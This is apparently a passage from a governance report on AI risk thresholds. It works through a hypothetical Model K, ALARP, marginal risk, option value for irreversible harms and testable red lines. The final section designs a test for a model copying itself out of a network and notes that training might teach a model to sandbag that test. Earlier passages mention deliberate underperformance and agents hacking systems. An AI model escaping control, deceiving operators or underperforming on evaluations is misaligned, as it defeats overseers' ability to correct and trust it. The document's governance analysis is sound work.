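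Regulators disagree widely about how much risk is acceptable, so a developer can find a precedent for almost any limit it prefers. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A developer that has met a fixed limit has no further reason under that rule to reduce the risk. British safety law avoids this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE divides risk into three bands:

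- In the unacceptable band, the activity has to stop or change, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- In the tolerable band, it may continue if the operator has assessed the risk properly, reduced it as far as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically.
- In the broadly acceptable band, the regulator does not usually ask for more, though operators must still take any reasonably practicable precautions.

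Most of the argument is about risks in the middle band. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for inspectors of hazardous chemical sites, reduces the test to two questions for the operator: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The only good answer to the second is that the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance valued a life saved at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the top of the band should spend up to ten times the value of the benefit.

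Suppose a severe incident involving Model K would do £50 million of damage, and a manual review of new accounts would halve the risk from 0.002 to 0.001 a year. The review would prevent an average of £50,000 of damage a year. If it costs £200,000, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. A regulator that required spending up to five times the benefit would make the developer pay for the review, even though Model K had already met the company's risk limit.

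The rule is vague because nobody has settled how the factor should rise with the risk, and an operator that doesn't look hard for further measures will not find any. A more basic difficulty for AI is that British inspectors start by expecting established good practice, whatever the risk estimate, and they would have much less of it to point to. Ziosi and colleagues find no stable scientific consensus on frontier AI safety, and some emerging practices may even undermine established risk management.

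### One case under several rules

The estimate for Model K is based on attackers making 20 serious attempts a year to shut down a hospital or public utility. Without the model's help, 1 per cent of attempts succeed, and 3 per cent would succeed with its full help. The developer's safeguards stop the model from helping in 80 per cent of the attempts where attackers seek its help, and those attempts then succeed at the unaided rate.

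If every attacker has access, the overall success rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 3% = 1.4%.

The model therefore raises the success rate by 0.4 percentage points. At 20 attempts a year, that adds 0.08 incidents a year (20 × 0.004), or one every 12 or 13 years. This is eight times the company's limit of 0.01 a year.

The developer can also restrict access. If basic identity checks let 1 attacker in 20 through, the figure falls to 0.004. The release would pass without the threefold safety margin in the company's rule, but fails with it because 3 × 0.004 is 0.012. If stricter vetting lets 1 attacker in 40 through, the figure is 0.002, or 0.006 with the margin, and the release passes.

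| Who gets access | Added incidents a year | With threefold margin | Company limit of 0.01 | UK criterion of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every attacker | 0.08 | 0.24 | Fails | Fails |
| 1 attacker in 20 | 0.004 | 0.012 | Fails because of the margin | Fails |
| 1 attacker in 40 | 0.002 | 0.006 | Passes | Fails |

The last column uses the British criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which is 1 in 5,000, or 0.0002. The risk from even the most restricted release is ten times that limit. The developer that weighed benefits against harms would still have released the model to everyone, so the choice of criterion can decide the outcome before anyone argues about the evidence.

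Being the strictest does not make the British criterion the right one. Model K's "severe incident" is a shutdown lasting more than a day, and most such shutdowns would not kill 50 people. If one in ten did, the most restricted release would be exactly at the British limit.

The two limits also cover different things. The British one applies to a single industrial activity, such as one company's chemical works or one pipeline. HSE based it on the risk from the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers judged just tolerable after improvements, and warns that it may not suit a burst dam or a stadium crush. The limit doesn't restrict the number of sites, so a country with 1,000 sites, each exactly at the limit, should expect one such accident every five years. A model used worldwide is arguably more like the whole industry than like one site, which would justify a looser limit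 for each model. But several developers may release models like K, and their risks add up.

British practice also offers a reason to be stricter with new products. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if a resident's risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, a limit ten times stricter than its general one for the public. It reasons that refusing permission for unbuilt houses costs little compared with altering what already exists. An unreleased model is similar to an unbuilt house, except that withholding the model also deprives people of its benefits.

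### How large a margin?

The decision in the middle case depended on the threefold margin, and the company could as easily have chosen a margin of two or five. Raman and colleagues offer a more principled approach, in which a developer can require either the average estimate or the upper end of the confidence interval to fall below the limit.

The difference is large for Model K. Its estimate is the product of three uncertain numbers: the attempts each year, the share of attackers who get access, and the rise in the success rate after safeguards. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that each number is within a factor of three of the truth, that the errors are independent, and that an estimate is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. The 90 per cent range for the restricted release then runs from about 0.0003 to 0.013 incidents a year. The average is 0.004, double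 the central estimate of 0.002, because the true figure can be much further above the central estimate than below it.

The release passes the first test because 0.004 is below 0.01, but it fails the second because 0.013 is above it. There is about an 8 per cent chance that the true risk exceeds the company's limit, even though the recorded figure is only 0.006 with the margin included. Allowing for a threefold error in each of three numbers requires a nearly sevenfold margin.

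A risk estimate whose range overlaps the limit need not lead to a refusal. Raman and colleagues would have the developer collect more data to narrow the range. This is sensible if the uncertainty comes from small tests, but more tests of the model will not show how many attackers there are.

They also recommend that some thresholds be applied as if the model had no built-in safeguards, because users can get around nearly all of them. On that basis, Model K's restricted release would add 20 × 1/40 × 0.02 = 0.01 incidents a year, which is not below the limit even before the margin is applied. The decision to release therefore depends on the 80 per cent figure for safeguards, and a reader of the record should check that figure first.

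Researchers have begun to model AI risk more systematically. Ziosi and colleagues note two 2025 proposals, by Wisakanto and colleagues and by Campos and colleagues, that adapt methods from nuclear power and aviation. Wisakanto's team uses probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts trace how a system's abilities could lead to harm and estimate how likely and how severe the outcomes would be. This produces a report card of risk levels for different areas.

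Raman and colleagues find such methods promising but are not yet confident enough to recommend any one of them on its own. They worry that relying only on probabilistic assessment would draw attention to quantifiable dangers.

Splitting a risk into stages can make an estimate harder to manipulate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release of the weapon, so that no assessor controls the total. But errors multiply across stages, so if five assessors each put their stage at half its true probability, the final estimate is 32 times too low. A developer should be more suspicious of a narrow final range than a wide one, because a wide range suggests that the analysts have been honest about this problem.

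### No worse than what is already available

Model K's estimate counts only the incidents that the model adds, which is called the marginal risk. It leaves out the 0.2 attacks a year that would succeed without the model. Focusing on marginal risk makes sense because refusing a release cannot prevent harm that would happen anyway.

Marginal risk depends on the baseline. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, attackers succeed 3 per cent of the time with or without Model K, so its marginal risk is zero and the developer could release it to everyone. Clauses that let a developer relax its rules once a competitor has released such a model rest on the same reasoning. Koessler and colleagues ask whether the baseline should include current AI systems and, if so, whether the company's own should count. They also warn against including models that competitors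 are expected to release, since each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

If the baseline moves with each release, permitted increases in risk compound. Suppose developers may release any model that raises the current level of risk by no more than 10 per cent, and five models in a row each use the full allowance. Every developer has followed the rule, but the risk has risen by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ = 1.61), from 0.2 incidents a year to 0.32.

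Raman and colleagues call this a slippery slope and object most strongly when developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, use their own earlier releases as the baseline. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot recall downloaded copies, so a bad release stays in the baseline permanently.

A fixed baseline stops the accepted level of risk from rising with each release. Developers could compare each model with the risk in a stated year, or with what an attacker could do using only a search engine. But the first release may use up the whole allowed increase in risk, leaving none for a safer model that arrives later. Companies can't easily divide that allowance among themselves, so a fixed baseline probably needs a regulator.

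The increase also has to be measured in absolute terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations have no numbers to compare with a limit, so they use a risk matrix. This is a grid with grades of likelihood along one side and grades of severity along the other, and each cell has a risk rating. The Pentagon's four levels of mishap risk come from such a grid.

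The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox set out the classic criticism of risk matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, suppose a matrix counts likelihood as "high" if it is at least 1 in 100 a year, and severity as "high" if it is at least 100 deaths. A risk is red if both are high and amber if only one is.

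A ferry has a 1.1 per cent chance each year of sinking and killing 110 people, so it is rated red. A dam has a 0.9 per cent chance each year of bursting and killing 900, so it is rated amber. The expected deaths are 1.2 a year for the ferry and 8.1 for the dam, so a manager who works through the red risks first will wrongly spend money on the ferry before the dam.

Cox showed that the problem is worst when the more severe risks are less likely, and that a matrix can then do worse than picking at random. Catastrophic AI risks usually follow this pattern. Finer grades reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Raman and colleagues suggest severity scales with steps such as 0 to 10 deaths and 11 to 100, which would still give a risk of 11 deaths the same grade as a risk of 100.

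A risk matrix is a reasonable way to separate trivial risks from serious ones in an afternoon, but it shouldn't be used to decide close cases. An organisation that uses one should keep the estimates behind each grade so that someone can spot a risk that was graded wrongly.

### Adding up different risks

Suppose Model K has ten separate routes to a severe incident, each with an estimated probability of 0.009 a year. Each is below the limit of 0.01, but together they come to 0.09, nine times the limit. The solution is to set a limit for the total and divide it among the routes, as the Concorde regulators did. Koessler and colleagues report that the US space industry instead had separate limits for debris, toxic release and blast during a rocket launch, each 30 in a million, and later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three.

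This works because the harms are alike. It also requires a fairly complete list of the ways things can go wrong, which rocket engineers have and AI developers mostly lack.

No accepted method exists for weighing unlike harms against each other. Suppose one version of Model K is expected to add 0.002 hospital shutdowns and 500 frauds a year, and another 0.006 shutdowns and 100 frauds. The first version would cause 0.004 fewer shutdowns but 400 more frauds, so it is safer only if one shutdown is worse than 100,000 frauds. Testing the model cannot settle how many frauds are as bad as one shutdown.

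HSE acknowledges that there are no generally agreed weights for comparing, say, the death of a child with that of an elderly person, or for irreversible harm to future generations. The EU's code of practice nevertheless requires developers to find the overall risk of a model acceptable, which they can only do by choosing weights, whether or not they write them down. A developer that cannot defend precise weights could at least test a range of them. If one version of a model is safer than another at every plausible weight, disagreement about the weights doesn't change which version is safer.

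### Capability thresholds as stand-ins for risk

Most frontier developers avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first set a risk threshold, then model how a capability could lead to harm, and work out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the threshold. It would rely mainly on the resulting capability threshold for day-to-day decisions.

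Model K shows how the conversion works. With the threefold margin, the estimate has to stay below 0.0033 incidents a year. If *p* is the success rate of attackers who get the model's full help, general release adds 20 × 0.2 × (*p* − 0.01) incidents a year. That stays within the limit only if *p* is below about 1.08 per cent, so the model may barely help attackers at all. With access restricted to 1 attacker in 40, *p* can reach 4.3 per cent. The company now has two capability thresholds, one for each kind of release. (Turning them into tests is a separate problem, since no evaluator could run enough real attacks to tell 1.08 per cent from 1 per cent.)

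Koessler and colleagues don't want risk thresholds alone to determine decisions while risk estimates remain this unreliable. A company might keep a capability threshold that looks too loose given its risk estimate if it has good reason to distrust the estimate. If the company applies a risk threshold directly and a model's estimated risk exceeds it, the company could have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. This is prudent, but it also gives a company that wants to launch a respectable reason to disregard an unfavorable estimate.

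Raman and colleagues build more caution into the capability thresholds themselves. For models that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, they consider the risk intolerable once a model is substantially more useful than existing sources such as scientific papers and manuals. Some developers set the threshold at the ability of a human expert. Raman and colleagues suggest a threshold well below that, perhaps halfway, especially for open-weight models. They would not treat every measurable improvement as intolerable, because that would give developers a reason to avoid sensitive tests.

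A sceptic can object that all the risk figures behind such thresholds are guesses. Nobody knows that there will be 20 attacks or that 3 per cent will succeed. There have been few AI accidents to learn from, and Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do while governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Multiplying guesses and reporting the product to two decimal places could make a weak case look scientific.

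Objections to publishing risk estimates predate AI. Many experts thought the figures for nuclear power were too uncertain and too hard for the public to understand, but the regulator, HSE, published them because it believed people were entitled to an accurate account of industrial risks.

A capability threshold contains the same guesses as a risk estimate. Raman and colleagues note that capability evaluations implicitly encode a tolerance for risk. A company that forbids general release above 1.08 per cent has assumed 20 attacks a year, safeguards that work 80 per cent of the time and a tolerable rate of 0.01 incidents. A company that picks its threshold by instinct also makes assumptions about attackers and safeguards, but its staff and critics can't check them.

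One advantage of capability thresholds is that the company makes its guesses once, in advance, rather than in the week before a launch, when everybody knows which answer would be convenient. But the guesses go out of date. If attacks triple to 60 a year, the threshold for general release should fall from 1.08 to 1.03 per cent. Staff can see this if they have the calculation, but if they have only the threshold, they will keep applying the old one.

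## Deciding when harm may be slow or irreversible

The developer of Model K has time to correct a mistaken decision. If criminals take over a vetted account, the company reopens the decision and can switch the model off. Rules that compare an estimate with a limit work well when people can notice and correct mistakes like this. They work less well when the harm appears years after the decision, builds up across many deployments or has no single cause. They work worst when the harm is irreversible, meaning that withdrawing the system would not undo it.

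### Harms that outlast the decision

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the model card that it could not add safeguards to other people's copies or revoke access to them. An expiry date on the risk-acceptance record would not affect those copies. The risk estimate also has to cover the whole time that copies may stay in use. A 1 in 100 annual risk of a severe incident may seem tolerable for a six-month permission, but if copies stay in use for 20 years, the chance of at least one such incident is about 18 per cent.

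An organisation can also lose the practical ability to withdraw a system it fully controls. Suppose the hospital has used its letter-writing model for six years. It has cut doctors' hours on the assumption that letters take two minutes, and nobody maintains the old templates. The medical director can still end the contract, but patients would wait longer to go home, so she may accept an error rate she would have refused at the start.

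Public services already depend on old computer systems in this way. The British government's *State of Digital Government Review* (2025) estimated that 28 per cent of central government's systems were outdated "legacy" technology. Evidence about AI is less direct. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers within days because users complained. Those users could have switched to another chatbot more easily than a benefits office could replace its claims system.

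People can also lose the skills they need to check a system or work without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain part of the fall. A manager who looked only at the examinations done with AI would have missed the fall.

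A similar loss of skill would make the hospital's risk estimate too low. If doctors come to catch only seven in ten of the model's omissions instead of nine, three times as many errors get past them, and the rate of harmful letters rises from 1 in 200,000 to about 1 in 67,000. That exceeds the hospital's limit of 1 in 100,000, even though nobody has changed the model and nothing has happened that would reopen the decision.

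Decisions that are sensible for each hospital can add up to a bad result for the region. One hospital can reasonably let its doctors' skills decline if it could borrow skilled staff from its neighbours in an emergency. If every hospital reasons this way, there will be no skilled staff to borrow, even though no single hospital caused the shortage.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974, economists showed why an irreversible choice needs a different calculation from a reversible one. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a planner who can develop land now or preserve it and decide later, but cannot restore it once it is developed. If she expects to learn more about the land's value, preserving it has an additional benefit, which they called quasi-option value, because she can act on what she learns. Claude Henry independently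 reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she is not particularly averse to risk.

Suppose deploying a system yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. If it is, deploying it for even one period causes an irreversible loss of 150. Deploying now is worth 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 = 5 on average, and never deploying is worth 0, so deployment looks better in a simple comparison.

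The developer could instead wait one period and learn whether the system is dangerous. It would give up the first 10, then deploy only if the system is safe. This is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, so waiting is better than deploying now.

If the developer waited and learned nothing, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so it would do better to abandon the system and get 0. The whole 9 therefore comes from what the developer expects to learn and is the quasi-option value.

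| Choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now; the loss is irreversible | 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150 | 5 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Deploy now; the harm can be stopped after one period at a loss of 15 | 10 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 | 17.5 |
| Wait, with a 50 per cent chance of detecting any danger | 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 140 | 2 |

Being able to stop the harm raises the value of deploying now from 5 to 17.5, well above the value of waiting. A developer may therefore gain more from making a system easy to withdraw than from studying it longer.

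The last row of the table shows how strongly the value of waiting depends on the quality of the investigation. If tests detect a dangerous system with probability *d* and never raise a false alarm, waiting is worth 14*d* − 5. This is more than 5 only if *d* exceeds 10/14, or about 71 per cent. If *d* is below about 36 per cent, the developer should not deploy even if the tests find nothing.

Delaying a release is worthwhile if developers use the time to learn more about the risks; otherwise it only postpones the benefits. OpenAI postponed the gpt-oss release in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that weights cannot be recalled once they are released. The company trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as an attacker with a copy might, and concluded that they did not reach its "High" threshold.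 This was a sensible use of the time, but the tests could not show what attackers would do with better training methods a few years later.

The date of the harm can also change the answer. Suppose the loss of 150 would come 30 years from now. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, it counts as 62 today, so deploying now is worth 13.8 and is better than waiting. At 1 per cent, it counts as 111, so deploying now is worth 8.9 and waiting is slightly better.

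Discounting makes sense for money if people will be richer in 30 years. It is harder to defend for deaths, since a rate of 3 per cent a year treats one death today as equal to 2.4 deaths in 30 years. Those later deaths include people not yet born, who cannot object to the decision, so the record should at least show the signatory whether a lower rate would reverse it.

### Precaution and its critics

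The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for harms that nobody fully understands, and it has weak and strong forms. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, contains a weak form, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. The Wingspread Statement, which scientists and campaigners wrote in 1998, contains a stronger form that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

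In the example above, the weak form justifies paying for tests because there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is dangerous. The strong form could forbid deployment indefinitely, because even clean test results may not prove the system safe. If the tests catch half of all dangerous systems and find nothing, the chance that this one is dangerous falls only to about 5 per cent.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including precaution itself, because inaction also carries risk. For instance, a hospital that rejects an AI model accepts the errors its doctors make without it. He thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, often the new ones, and overlook others.

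The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offers a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He recommends choosing the option with the least bad worst case only when people have no reliable probabilities, some options could lead to an unacceptable outcome, and they care little about the gains they would give up by being cautious. This avoids paralysis in ordinary cases. It is less useful to a hospital, which would care about those gains because a better system could save lives.

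Sunstein himself supports extra caution about irreversible and catastrophic harms because of option value, which seems the best way to reconcile the two sides. The deaths that a delay causes should count as lost benefits, and there may be enough of them to justify deploying. But delay has option value because the developer can end it at any time, while it can never stop its weights from circulating once they are released.

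### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting has a further weakness, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, laboratory tests cannot measure how dependent hospitals will become on a system before any hospital uses it. Collingridge advised choosing decisions that are easy to correct and keeping alternatives available.

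Staged release follows this advice by letting a few people use the system first. Suppose a pilot with a tenth of the users yields 1 instead of 10 in the first period, reduces any loss to a tenth, and reveals whether the system is dangerous. The pilot is then worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 15 = 8.5. This is slightly worse than waiting for perfect laboratory tests (9) but far better than waiting for tests that catch half of all dangers (2).

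If one user can cause the whole loss, for example by leaking the weights or starting an epidemic, the pilot is worth 1 + 9 − 15 = −5. A pilot therefore suits harms that grow with use, such as dependence or wrong letters, but not harms that one person could cause.

A pilot must also run long enough for the harm to appear, and it must measure that harm. Three months of letters with few errors would show nothing about doctors' skills unless someone also tested the doctors without the model. OpenAI's sequence of research, internal use and outside release has a similar limitation, because its programmers may discover that a model deletes files but will not learn how five years of use affects a benefits office.

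### What current frameworks leave out

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI defines the last criterion as harm that people feel immediately or that becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Because of the word "or", some slow harms can meet the criteria. A gradual loss of human control could qualify if it were both measurable and impossible to repair. The hospital's dependence on its model probably wouldn't, because in principle the hospital could rehire doctors and rebuild its templates at any time. Doing so would cost more each year, but the criteria don't address rising costs.

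There are good reasons for a short list. OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and a company cannot set a testable threshold for something it cannot measure. But requiring measurement will tend to exclude harms that researchers have neglected. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, the first version, had a workstream for finding "unknown unknowns". The 2025 version instead has "research categories", which cover dangers that somebody has already named, such as models that deliberately underperform in tests.

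OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category until 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category. According to Fortune (2025), the earlier policy barred OpenAI from releasing a model above "medium", so a further rise could have blocked a launch. OpenAI says it made the change because persuasion does not meet the framework's criteria and many of the problems it raises need solutions across society. The company now relies on its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

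The second reason has some merit, because testing whether a model can change one person's mind in a conversation tells a developer little about whether a million conversations will change an election. However, the change also removed a rule that could stop a release. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Model Spec of October 2026 lists human agency as one of its five core values, and that OpenAI accepts current models do not fully reflect the document. A list of values does not set a level of persuasiveness at which the company must hold a model back.

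The European Union made the opposite choice. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of its code for general-purpose AI, requires every signatory to assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, and includes it because it could undermine democracy and fundamental rights. A risk can qualify as systemic without being hard to reverse, since the chapter treats difficulty of reversal as a "contributing" characteristic. The European Commission's AI Office began to enforce the underlying law on 2 August 2026, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists manipulation among the risks that developers of the most advanced models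 must address.

OpenAI therefore covers manipulation in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for regulators. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and estimates severity and probability only for the other three risks. The published summary has no table of tiers for manipulation, but the full version may. OpenAI thinks monitoring after deployment may work better than testing beforehand. Regulators and companies are still working out the method. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a Commission taskforce with the code's signatories discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios.

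The European code also has gaps. It covers risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so it probably wouldn't cover the loss of skill caused by an ordinary letter-writing model. Its incident rules suit sudden events better than gradual ones. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death, counted from when they learn of their model's involvement. But if a hospital gradually becomes unable to manage without a model, nobody can say on which day that happened. The code also defines post-market monitoring as ending when the developer stops offering the model, even though downloaded copies may still be running.

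Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, a German report on a taskforce meeting in July 2026, describes the AI Office's position that developers can analyse how people actually use a model and include the results in their risk assessments. Usage data could reveal growing dependence if someone decided to look for it.

OpenAI's planned revision of its Preparedness Framework could also change the scope. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to Astra's hacking abilities. A revision prompted by hacking will not necessarily deal with slow harms. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dates from 2023. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version.

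### Designing the record for slow harm

An organisation can cover these harms in its own records without waiting for a framework to include them. It can start with a reversibility rating that covers what withdrawing the system would achieve, how long it would take and who would pay for it. The scale below is one way to do this.

| Rating | Effect of withdrawal | Example | Extra requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
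| 1 | Restores the earlier position within days | Letter model on two wards | None |
| 2 | Stops the harm, but recovery takes months | Letter model across the hospital, old templates gone | A funded fallback and a yearly withdrawal test |
| 3 | Stops new harm, but past harm remains | A model that leaks patients' records | Staged release, and a more senior signatory |
| 4 | Does not stop the harm | Released weights | A risk estimate for the whole period in which copies may be used |

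The rating describes the deployment as well as the model, and it can get worse over time. The letter model's rating starts at 1 and moves to 2 as wards give up their alternatives. Someone should therefore rate the deployment again before each expansion, while the hospital can still decide to keep the templates.

The hospital can check the rating with a withdrawal test. Before the full launch, it switches the model off for a week on the pilot wards, without extra staff, and records how many patients go home late and how many letters contain serious omissions. If the wards cannot cope, the rating is wrong. The test will be easiest to pass at launch, because the doctors will not yet have had time to forget how to work without the model, so the hospital should repeat it every year. Since the test could harm patients, the hospital should also choose a quiet week and set a point at which it will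 switch the model back on.

Cumulative indicators can reveal changes that no single incident would. The hospital could plant 200 omissions a year in draft letters and count how many the doctors catch, correcting any they miss before the letters go out. A sample of 200 is enough to distinguish a catch rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent fairly reliably. The hospital could also track the share of doctors who have written a letter unaided in the past six months. Each indicator needs a threshold at which the hospital reopens the decision, because a slow decline rarely looks urgent in any one month.

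Each indicator also needs a named owner with the time and access to measure it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the European code's separation of owning a risk from monitoring it, which is useful here too. At the hospital, the medical director might own the risk of lost skill while the head of training monitors it, so that the person who benefits from the saved hours does not also measure the loss of skill. A regional health authority would have to own the indicator for how many neighbouring hospitals rely on the same supplier, because no hospital can count them itself.

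Finally, reviews have to continue after the people who launched the system have left. Model K's permission lapses after six months, which is sensible for a risk of sudden attacks but too short to reveal a slow decline. For the letter model, the hospital could add reviews after one, three and seven years and write down what it expects to find, for example that doctors will still catch at least 85 per cent of planted omissions in the third year. The duty to carry out these reviews should belong to a post, with a named holder who formally hands it to a successor.

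The European code requires developers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, so the evidence may survive for a late review. But a duty to keep documentation does not oblige anyone to review it. The hospital could make its permission for the model expire if no review takes place, provided the latest withdrawal test showed that the wards can manage without the model.

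## Writing a red line that can be tested

The hospital reopens its decision on the letter model if doctors catch too few of the planted omissions. That rule works because someone can count the omissions, whereas many proposed red lines for AI include nothing to count. Almost everyone would support "No system that could escape human control", for example, but two honest experts could examine the same model and disagree about whether it had crossed that line.

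### Uses, behaviour, capabilities and risk

A red line can limit how people use AI, how a system behaves, what it can do, or how much risk it creates. The choice affects who can observe a breach and how early.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets red lines on how AI is used. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website, lists public social scoring and subliminal manipulation among the Act's bans. If a city used AI to score its residents and refused housing to those with low scores, the residents could complain to a regulator, but only after the scoring had begun. Subliminal manipulation is harder to police because the victims don't notice it.

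A red line on behaviour limits what the system itself may do. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell and other members of the forum's council on AI give the example that an AI agent must not spy on people through webcams, even if spying would help with a legitimate request. They also suggest a line against breaking into computer systems. The operator can detect a break-in if somebody is watching its logs. Otherwise, the victim may discover it first. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* refers to several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, so agents have already done what this line would forbid.

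Company thresholds mostly concern capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic promised to add new security protections before releasing any model that could help a "moderately-resourced state program" develop chemical and biological weapons, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. Such a threshold is a red line only if the company would hold the model back when the protections aren't ready. Testers can detect a capability before it harms anyone, but they need access to the model.

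A red line on risk limits the probability of harm, as aviation regulators' limits on catastrophic failures do. Because nobody can observe a probability, analysts have to estimate it beforehand, and accident records may take decades to show that the estimate was wrong.

A red line in force ignores benefits by design, which critics object to, but its drafters can consider benefits when they choose what to forbid. A ban on models that can find exploitable software flaws would keep Model K from vetted organisations that would use it to repair those flaws. A ban on giving such models to unvetted users would preserve most of that benefit. But if a single misuse could start an epidemic, a ban on misuse comes too late, and a ban on the capability itself is probably worth the lost benefits.

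### What a usable line specifies

Russell and his colleagues want red lines to be clear, to forbid only what is obviously unacceptable, and to apply everywhere. They admit that some of their own examples fall short. Whether a chatbot has given someone effective advice on a weapon of mass destruction depends partly on what that person already knew, and defamation law differs between countries.

One way to make a red line clearer is to define what is definitely acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then use specific cases to narrow the grey area between them. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* recommends this method and finds it easier to apply to self-replication, which involves identifiable actions, than to "power-seeking". It tentatively defines power-seeking as an action that gives the system "a substantially greater capability to achieve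 goals in future", but this definition arguably also covers an assistant installing a useful program.

Even with a good definition, staff need to know six things before they can apply a line:

- what to measure;
- what value counts as crossing;
- which test to use, and who runs it;
- what happens if the model crosses the line;
- how quickly it must happen;
- what would permit work to resume.

The value at which a red line is set needs particular care. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. If a company had drawn a line at "four-hour tasks" without naming a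 success rate, its staff could have argued either way about whether the model had crossed it.

Outsiders should also be able to check the condition for resuming work. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's latest model. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The date is useful, but nobody outside Anthropic can test whether the company is satisfied.

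### From a slogan to a test

The table shows the red line "No system that could escape human control" rewritten in five steps. Each step makes the line easier to test but leaves something out.

| Step | New wording | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Name an act | No system that can copy itself to an outside computer and keep running there without permission | Other ways to lose control, such as a model that deceives its operators without copying itself |
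| Describe a test | Testers tell the model to copy itself out of a test network, with its safeguards off and an employee's usual tools | Escape routes that the test network doesn't contain |
| Set a value | One success in 300 attempts counts as crossing | Success rates too low to show up in 300 attempts |
| Name the tester and dates | An outside evaluator runs the test before internal use and every three months afterwards | Abilities that appear between tests |
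| Set the consequences | The developer cuts off the model's network access within an hour and stops all use within a day. Use may resume when the evaluator finds no way out of a copy of the developer's strengthened network in 300 attempts | The benefits of the model during the stoppage |

The resumption test concerns the network because the developer may not be able to remove the model's ability to copy itself. Further training might only teach the model to fail when tested for that ability, without removing it.

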